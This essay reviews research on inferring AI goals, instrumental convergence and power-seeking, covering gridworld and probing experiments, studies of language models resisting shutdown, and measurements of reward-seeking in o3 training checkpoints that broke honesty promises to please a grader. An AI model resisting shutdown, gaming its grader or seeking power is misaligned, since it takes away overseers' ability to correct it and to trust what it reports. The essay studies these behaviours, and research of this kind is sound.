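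Other candidate goals remain tied because nobody can build the environment that would tell them apart. In Amin and Singh's grid, an experimenter who builds walls can't make a single step lead from one corner to the opposite one. For AI systems, the situation that would distinguish the goals may be too dangerous to create. If two candidate goals differ only over what the system would do with control of a power grid, an experimenter will want to use a simulation, and the result will then depend on whether the system takes the simulation to be real.

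A changed environment also tests what the agent believes. If someone swaps rooms 1 and 5 overnight, an agent that wants room 1 may still turn right in the morning because it doesn't know about the swap. The experimenter has to make sure the agent knows the new layout, for example by letting the agent see it.

Changes in competence raise a similar difficulty. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on text grids made 97% of its moves optimally on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. All its moves were optimal in grids without inner walls, compared with 67% in dense mazes. Someone who moved this model from a small open grid to a large maze could easily mistake the drop in optimal moves for a change of goal.

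One remedy is to change the environment without changing its difficulty. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated, or transposed each grid, or swapped its start and goal, all of which preserve the number of walls and the length of the shortest path. None of their measures changed significantly. This counts against explanations such as a habit of moving up and to the right, which would have worked well in some grids and badly in their mirror images.

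### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues doubt that Amin and Singh's guarantees apply to agents built on language models. The guarantees assume the agent maximises its reward perfectly and carries its goal into every new environment without error. In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues therefore test particular alternatives to the assigned goal instead of trying to recover a whole reward function.

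One of these alternatives was the attraction to useless keys that the model had already shown. To test this further, the researchers built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. Even a slight preference for keys could then determine which path the model took, much as a small reward at y decides between equally short routes to x. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without the key.

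We might expect an indifferent agent to take each path half the time, so 67% suggests some attraction to the key. But the model could have favoured that path for another reason, and the published results don't include how often it took that path when there was no key. They do show that its routes with and without the key overlapped by only about two thirds on average.

The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes came from representing the grid incorrectly. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but identified walls much less reliably.

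Arghal and colleagues judged the model's moves against the decoded maps, which seem to reflect how the model represented each grid. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Among the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded one, ranging from 37% in the densest mazes to 88% in grids with few walls. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the environment rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

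The 58% should be compared with a baseline, however. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a wrong map chosen at random would make many mistakes look sensible. That may partly explain why the figure is highest where there are few walls. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map in most conditions. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square.

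The map that the probes decoded was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards, while their accuracy in predicting its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more moves were also easier to decode before reasoning. The model seems to represent a rough map and a longer plan at first, and then mainly the next step.

Showing that the map guides the moves requires changing the map and seeing the moves change, as in the causal test. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying in internal activity from a grid with the agent or the goal in another place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing it in one layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. So it remains unproven that the model uses the map the probes found.

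### A wish to survive or a reading of the instructions

An AI system that resists being switched off may want to survive, but it may also want to finish its task. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown.

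Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the test but told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini then stopped resisting. A system whose main goal was survival should have resisted under both sets of instructions, whereas one whose goal was to follow instructions should have resisted only when it took the problems to be the main instruction. The result favours instruction-following as the explanation for these models in this setting.

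Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance to shutdown depended on how clearly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown, and on whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. The first effect does not rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction can override. Unclear priorities alone don't readily explain the second, although a model imitating stories about AI could show it without preferring to survive.

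### Changing beliefs and leaving the world alone

A model can do exactly what its developers want because it shares their aim or because it expects a high score for doing so. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes two models that both solve a coding task as intended. One never thinks about how its work will be scored. The other considers a shortcut but rejects it because a grader would probably notice. Although the second model has done nothing wrong, Meinke calls it reward-seeking, meaning that it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly.

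In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two motives by changing a model's beliefs about what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards is also unreliable, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants.

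The researchers therefore trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preferences as established facts. The documents covered what graders and others wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the models couldn't copy an example.

Their first attempts changed one belief at a time and failed. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Its true target was invisible, since every authority's preference seemed to carry over to every other. The solution was to put two authorities in direct conflict and then swap them. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

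gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the opposite) − (rate of f when the preferences are swapped).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. This is like moving room 1 from one door to the other, except that the researchers change only the model's beliefs about the doors.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

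Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader during training. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap between the two changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind.

Another test forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task.

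| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before this extra training, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Most of the gap between its conditions therefore comes from becoming honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. An observer who saw only the 9% rate might have thought the model valued its promises.

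Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and note that on some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents.

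vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its training run differs from the original one in many ways, so the reason for the different result isn't clear.

Even a large gap leaves one ambiguity that the method isn't designed to resolve. A model may pursue the grader's approval as an end, or as a means to avoid modification, keep its options open or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model follows the grader while someone is supervising it. Researchers might separate the two by convincing the model that a grader still scores its work but that the scores no longer affect anything. A model that pursues approval for its own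 sake should keep trying to please the grader, while one that pursues it as a means should stop.

### Why varied training may not settle the matter

Varying the environment in training, as well as in testing, can rule out narrower goals. An agent trained in mazes with many different mixtures of keys and chests would have to learn that keys alone earn nothing. But variety can't rule out the goal "do whatever earns reward here", because it fits every training environment, however varied they are.

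Training in more varied environments may even favour a strategy that works in all of them. With ten times as many environments and the same total training, that strategy gets as much practice as before, while a trick that works in only one environment gets a tenth as much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

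An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* explores how variety could act as such a pressure. In each environment, the system can earn reward either by reasoning about what the grader wants or by using a skill specific to the task. The system gets better at each with use, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. If reasoning about the grader starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it takes over once there are enough different environments. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

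The conclusion depends heavily on these conditions. If thinking about the grader helps only a system that already has the specific skill, as one commenter suggested, it takes extra effort for little benefit and may never spread. Another pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments. Varied training could therefore favour ordinary general skills as much as reward-seeking. The post describes several of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic, such as the assumption that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.

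A model's starting point also matters when two motives earn the same reward. Training rewards what a model does, whatever its reasons, so it can't directly favor pursuing the developers' aim over seeking the grader's approval while both lead to the same actions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect in such cases. A way of thinking that is slightly more common before training is used more during training, which can make it more common still. Two models could then go through the same environments, earn the same reward and end up with different motives.

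## What a high score shows about instrumental convergence

Suppose a system scores highly for goal-directedness, several candidate goals fit every test result, and gathering resources would help with all of them. People often conflate two inferences about such a system. The first is that power helps with most goals, so the agent will seek power. The second is that the agent seeks power, so it has a goal. Each inference needs its own evidence, and a high score supports both less than it seems to.

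### From seeking power to having a goal

As before, an agent whose favourite room is chosen at random from the five goes Right with probability 0.8, and a random mover does so with probability 0.5, so going Right is 1.6 times as likely from the agent. An observer who gave the system a 10% chance of being an agent should raise that to 15% after seeing it go Right.

Adding open rooms doesn't help much. With n open rooms and one closed room, an agent with a random favourite goes Right with probability n/(n + 1), so the ratio is

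n/(n + 1) ÷ 1/2 = 2n/(n + 1).

With nine open rooms, an agent with a goal is 1.8 times as likely to go Right as the random mover. This ratio never reaches 2, because the random mover goes Right half the time and the agent's probability of going Right stays below 1. One move of this kind therefore gives less than one bit of evidence for a goal, however many rooms it keeps open. Even with a million rooms beyond the hallway, the observer's estimate that the agent has a goal would rise only from 10% to 18%.

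The ratio also depends on treating every room as equally likely to be the favourite. If the closed room has a prior weight of w, the ratio is 2(1 − w). At w = 1/2 the ratio is 1, so going Right isn't evidence either way. At w = 0.7 it is 0.6, so going Right is evidence against the system being an agent. A weight that high could be reasonable if, for example, designers had trained most systems of this kind to wait in room 5.

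The limit of one bit applies to a single choice between two options. If the first room had ten doors and only one led to the hallway, choosing it could be almost ten times as likely from an agent. Repeated runs can also strengthen the evidence against chance. Five runs that all start with Right are 0.8 × 2⁵ = 25.6 times as likely from an agent as from a mover that tosses a new coin each time. But they are only 0.8 times as likely from an agent as from a machine that always turns right, and that ratio would be the same after a thousand such runs. Repeated power-seeking can therefore rule out chance without showing whether the system has a goal or just a habit of picking things up, like the language model that fetched keys it had no use for.

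Worries about power-seeking usually concern more elaborate behavior, such as an AI system finding a password, copying itself to another computer and deleting the record. This would be strong evidence of a goal because the sequence is hard to produce by accident. No random process would do it, and few simple habits would. An agent that took fifty careful steps to lock itself in room 5 would give equally strong evidence of a goal while giving up nearly all its options.

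### A correlation built into the score

Xu and Rivera found that their score correlated with features of power-seeking policies, such as avoiding self-loops. The more goal-directed policies tended to keep their options open. This is hard to read as evidence for instrumental convergence, because the score rises by definition with the number of reward functions a policy serves, and keeping options open is a way of serving many reward functions.

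The circularity is exact in the five-room example. Suppose each agent has one favourite room, worth 1, and all five rooms are equally likely to be the favourite. The expected utility of the best room still within reach, which is the core of POWER, is 0.8 after going Right and 0.2 after going Left. The sampling ratio is twice that in each case: 1.6 for policies that start with Right and 0.4 for policies that start with Left. The two quantities therefore correlate perfectly, and we can work this out without observing any system. If 70% of agents preferred room 5, both quantities would favour Left and would still correlate perfectly.

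The correlation can be defended as only a check of the score against known theorems. Xu and Rivera point out that it is hard to establish the ground truth about goal-directedness, so they need an outside standard, and they use the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Similarly, if a new thermometer reads 100 degrees in boiling water, that is evidence that the thermometer works, but we learn nothing new about water from it. This defence seems right as far as it goes, since the classifiers could have failed the check, and on the Taxi game they more or less did. But Xu and Rivera also describe the result as connecting their score to properties "that we expect goal-directed agents to have", and here that expectation comes largely from the theorems.

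Independent evidence would need a score that doesn't count goals. The best-fit version of MEG comes closer, but it still gives a higher score to the path to room 1 than to the path to room 5, because reaching room 1 takes three particular moves and reaching room 5 takes only one. Dividing each score by the highest score available for the stated goal would remove that advantage. A researcher could then select systems that score well on tasks where extra resources are useless, and test whether they gather more resources elsewhere than low-scoring systems do.

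### How much power the risk argument needs

The other inference, from what most goals favour to what an agent will do, matters more for arguments about risk. Thorstad starts from an argument by Joe Carlsmith, in which people build capable agents, some of the misaligned ones seek power over humans, and the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control. This argument requires what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It isn't enough that many agents would pursue power to some degree, since hardly any of the people who want to be paid also want to rule the world.

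Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues to support that claim. First, the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. A system bent on taking over would resist shutdown, but so might a system with other aims. Second, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Third, even an agent that only wants to save whales seeks "power" in their sense.

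The second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland contains more futures than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. Something similar happens if we divide room 5 into sixteen corners, each with an independent utility. Right is then the best first move for only 20% of draws, down from 80%, and the sampling ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.4.

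Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If a sensible agent would regard all the corners as much the same, then counting states doesn't predict what agents do, including in the case of shutdown. A defender could answer that we should count only the differences an agent is likely to care about. That seems reasonable, but it requires an assumption about the agent's goals, which the counting was supposed to avoid. The first possibility also seems less reassuring outside the model. A real Dreamland would run on computers that somebody could unplug, so an agent that preferred to be there might still have reason to control the power supply.

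The third objection is that the share of reward rearrangements favouring a behaviour doesn't show how likely that behaviour is. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. But his upbringing didn't assign the values at random, so it doesn't follow that he is lucky to have turned out helpful, or that most people raised similarly would be criminals. Likewise, most rearrangements of a harmless agent's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown although its training was never likely to produce any of them.

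This last objection seems the strongest, because it applies however one counts. It doesn't settle what training does produce, but Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. An agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but a catastrophe would require one that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or values something else enough to outweigh that harm. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it answered that it would not. He also argues that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. But a model's answer about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of how it will act, and GPT-OSS-20B did sometimes pick up useless keys. That is a very small misdeed, though, and Thorstad's claim is about how severe misalignment is likely to be.

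### Random desires produce biases

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random. When n acts are available, he counts an act as convergent if an agent with random desires would choose it with a probability above 1/n. This is a weak requirement, and he finds three kinds of choice that meet it.

Agents with randomly drawn utilities are more likely to choose acts with less uncertain outcomes. Suppose one door leads to room 1, another to room 2, and a third to either room 3 or room 4, depending on a coin toss. If the agent's utilities for the rooms follow independent normal distributions with the same mean and spread, it chooses each of the first two doors 35% of the time and the third 30%. Averaging the utilities of two rooms makes extreme values less common, so the third door is less often the best or the worst of the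 three.

Agents with random utilities also lean towards keeping their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It may care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes, each with its own random utility. The agent keeps its desires in two of them, and the better of those two beats the third with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

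Finally, random agents tend to make choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes of independent random value, the agent waits on the first day unless the first prize is the best, so it has an 80% chance of waiting, the same as its chance of going Right.

Gallow warns against confusing a preference for more choices with a preference for survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan stops immediately and every other plan starts with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random desires will usually prefer to pull it. This would be strange for an agent with ordinary desires. It happens because Gallow lets the agent care separately about each way the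 game might end, including stopping after exactly four rounds.

He allows this because a real agent may care about what it does on the way to an outcome. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π might not want to stop to seize the world's computers. In the five-room example, utility has so far depended only on the final room. Under the same assumption, each of the eight sequences of moves has its own independent utility instead. Four sequences start with Right and four with Left, so Right is the best first move for half the draws, and seeing it provides no evidence of a goal.

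The biases can also conflict. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that an early act with many later choices is favored because more plans include it and disfavored because its results are less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. A bias toward an act also doesn't make the act likely. People asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. He concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

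### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis against Gallow and against an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His random agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes. He assumes that rearranging its utilities never changes their probability, that every range of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). How well power predicts the agent's choices depends on the definition of "larger".

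The strongest result applies when one set lies strictly inside another. Suppose an agent can choose any of the five rooms in either of two buildings. The controls always work in one building, but in the other a fault sends the agent to a random room one time in ten. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all the rooms prefers the working controls. The prediction is weaker if one set merely contains another. Offered a hallway to rooms 1 to 4 or a corridor to rooms 1 and 2 only, a random agent takes the hallway 75% of the time. Half the time its favourite of the four is room 3 or 4, so it takes the hallway. Otherwise both routes lead to its favourite, and it chooses between them at random.

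In the original example, the two sets don't overlap because room 5 isn't among the open rooms. We can compare them only if we let room 5 trade places with one of the others. For such comparisons, Tarsney proves that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but it may be no more likely. Suppose one button leads to rooms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A second button lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same rooms, one with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and a more extreme one with (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second button gives more power, but an agent presses it only if it prefers room 2 to room 1, so a random agent is equally likely to press either button. The more extreme lottery doesn't change the odds because any agent that would choose it would have pressed the second button anyway.

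Some options can't be ranked. For example, one machine lets an agent rule out one of the five rooms, then picks one of the other four at random. Another lets the agent favour one room, which is then picked with probability 3/7, while each of the others has probability 1/7.

| Agent | Utility from ruling out a room | Utility from favouring a room |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any room but one | 1 | 0.86 |
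| Content with only one room | 0.25 | 0.43 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Random agents could be drawn from a population made up almost entirely of either kind. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one random agents are more likely to choose.

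Gallow objected that calling power useful is trivial if power means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, since even free birthday candles are useful in that sense. Tarsney replies that agents will also take risks to gain power. With the faulty controls, an agent that wants only room 1 has an expected utility of 0.92, so it would accept up to an 8% risk of the worst outcome in exchange for controls that always work. An agent content with any of four rooms has an expected utility of 0.98 and would accept at most a 2% risk.

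The predictions become more useful when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want that, unless its prospects were already very good or seeking it required large sacrifices. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world of many strong competitors, where no agent can hope for that much power and every attempt closes off other options. He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering a pizza will each go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

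### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to replace random goals with goals that training could have produced. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. This is a candidate set, with training as the observed behaviour. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and argue as follows:

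1. Training says nothing about the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so one can rearrange those rewards and still have a compatible goal.
2. Suppose some compatible goal makes shutdown optimal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it could collect the reward of another state many times. The shutdown state must therefore have the higher reward of the two.
3. Swap those two rewards. The other state now has the high reward, and the agent can return to it repeatedly, so carrying on is better.
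4. If n different states can take part in such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, by the same counting as for the five rooms.

The number of states that qualify depends on how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if reaching it takes at most 21 more steps than reaching shutdown.

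The prediction here depends on goal ambiguity, since training leaves many compatible goals open and nobody knows which one the agent has. But going from what most compatible goals imply to what this agent will probably do requires assuming that training picks one of those goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. *The Veto Variable* observes that they have replaced one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training.

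The last assumption on the list rules out some ordinary cases. Suppose an agent learned in other buildings to look for a red chair. If none of the five rooms contains anything from its training, four fifths of the compatible goals favour Right. But if room 5 has a red chair, the agent may well go Left, and counting the ways to rearrange the other rooms' rewards doesn't change that.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends instrumental convergence without assuming random goals. Gathering resources often leads to results that training rewards, so training may reinforce the gathering itself. This may have happened to the agent that learned to collect keys because keys opened chests. Penalising the cases that supervisors notice could then teach a system to gather resources in ways they don't notice. On this account, the tendency depends on what training rewarded,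 and researchers can test that by changing whether gathering leads to reward.

### Turner's change of mind

Turner did the most to develop these counting arguments and is also their sharpest critic. In 2021 Turner told the podcast AXRP that only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI maximised them over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli then warned that retargetable training might eventually produce systems that seek power over humans. Turner later regretted the work and objected to counting arguments in general in the memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

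Part of the objection is about the word "reward". In training, the reward is a number that controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained system need not represent that number or try to increase it. If it doesn't, the reward functions that fit the training record aren't a list of goals the system might have.

Counting the functions that fit the training data can mislead us about what a network will learn, because gradient-based training is much more likely to produce some functions than others. Turner gives the example of a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong. A count would therefore lead us to expect that the network has learned nothing useful, but trained networks do learn to add.

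Turner made the same complaint about the training-compatible set, that it is useless for prediction. His example was a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes the mouse sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for that corner, but few of the reward functions that fit the training would have led it to either. Krakovna replied that the theorem is meant to predict only that most compatible goals share a tendency to seek power, not where the mouse goes. That answers Turner's complaint, but it doesn't justify the figure of n/(n + 1), because if training favours goals close to whatever earned reward, a goal and its rearranged versions are no longer equally likely.

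Later evidence weakens the first part of the objection. Turner wrote in the memo that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that deliberately seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues have since found that later checkpoints of o3 increasingly sided with what they took to be their grader's preferences, so training can evidently produce something close to reward-seeking. But this is one specific target that training had rewarded, so the finding supports the view that training selects goals predictably and doesn't support the view that goals are drawn at random.

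In the memo, Turner still lists other worries about AI, such as people building language models into autonomous agents and instructing them to carry out large projects, and states misusing AI.

### What would count as evidence

The two sides disagree more about what they expect to find than about what to look for. Krakovna and Kramar ask for research into how likely their assumptions are to be true. Gallow wants empirical work on which desires future systems will have, if any. Thorstad wants proponents of the argument to state their assumptions about a system's design, capacity to learn and training. Tarsney thinks the argument still needs a well-motivated distribution of goals and an estimate of how bad the consequences of a failed bid for power would be. Turner judges a theory of training by whether it predicts a network's behaviour in advance.

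A small experiment could meet several of these demands. Researchers could train a hundred agents from different random starting points in other buildings, show each one the plan of the five-room building, and count how many enter the hallway. They could then repeat the test with room 5 divided into sixteen different corners, and again in a mirror image of the original building.

| How training works | Original building | Room 5 divided | Mirror image |
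|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals, one utility per room | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Random goals, one utility per room or corner | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A habit of turning right | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No goal and no habit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A learned liking for closed rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a hundred agents, chance would move these figures by only about five percentage points, so the rows would be easy to tell apart. Real agents would probably match none of the rows exactly. Changing the training buildings would show how much the result depends on training. Critics of counting would have to explain a figure that stayed near 80% across many kinds of training. If the figure varied between 0% and 100%, defenders would have to give up the idea that most goals fitting the training are about equally likely.

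Even a steady 80% would fall short of what Thorstad asks for, since entering a hallway harms nobody. A better test of his claim would make entering the hallway harm someone else, gradually increase that harm, and record how large it gets before the agents choose room 5.

### Whether ignorance of the goal weakens the prediction

When the candidate goals agree about the next move, the convergence thesis does let an observer predict, as Bostrom wanted, what an agent with an unknown final goal will do. An observer who has ruled out only room 5 can confidently predict Right. Learning whether the agent wants room 1 or room 3 would not improve that prediction, because it applies to every agent whose goal is still on the list.

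Suppose the observer doesn't know how training distributes goals and can say only that the weight on room 5 is between 0.1 and 0.7. The probability of Right is then between 0.3 and 0.9. Giving every room equal weight would produce a precise 0.8, but only because the observer chose that prior. The theorems can't narrow the range, because they assume that rearranged goals are treated equally.

At best, a high goal-directedness score supports the assumption that the agent has learned some goal, which is one of several assumptions Krakovna and Kramar need for their convergence argument. It isn't evidence that training selects the goal more randomly or that the agent gives more weight to future reward. How the agent got the score also matters. If it did so by gathering resources, a forecast that it will gather more is mostly an extrapolation from its past behavior, and would be equally justified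 if that behavior were only a habit. A high score on tasks where resources didn't help would be better grounds for applying the convergence argument to new situations.

People also need different levels of confidence for different purposes. Gallow and Thorstad ask whether catastrophe is the likely outcome, and a modest bias towards keeping options open doesn't establish that. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. A developer deciding whether to install an off-switch needs much less evidence than a forecaster who says the system will resist it.
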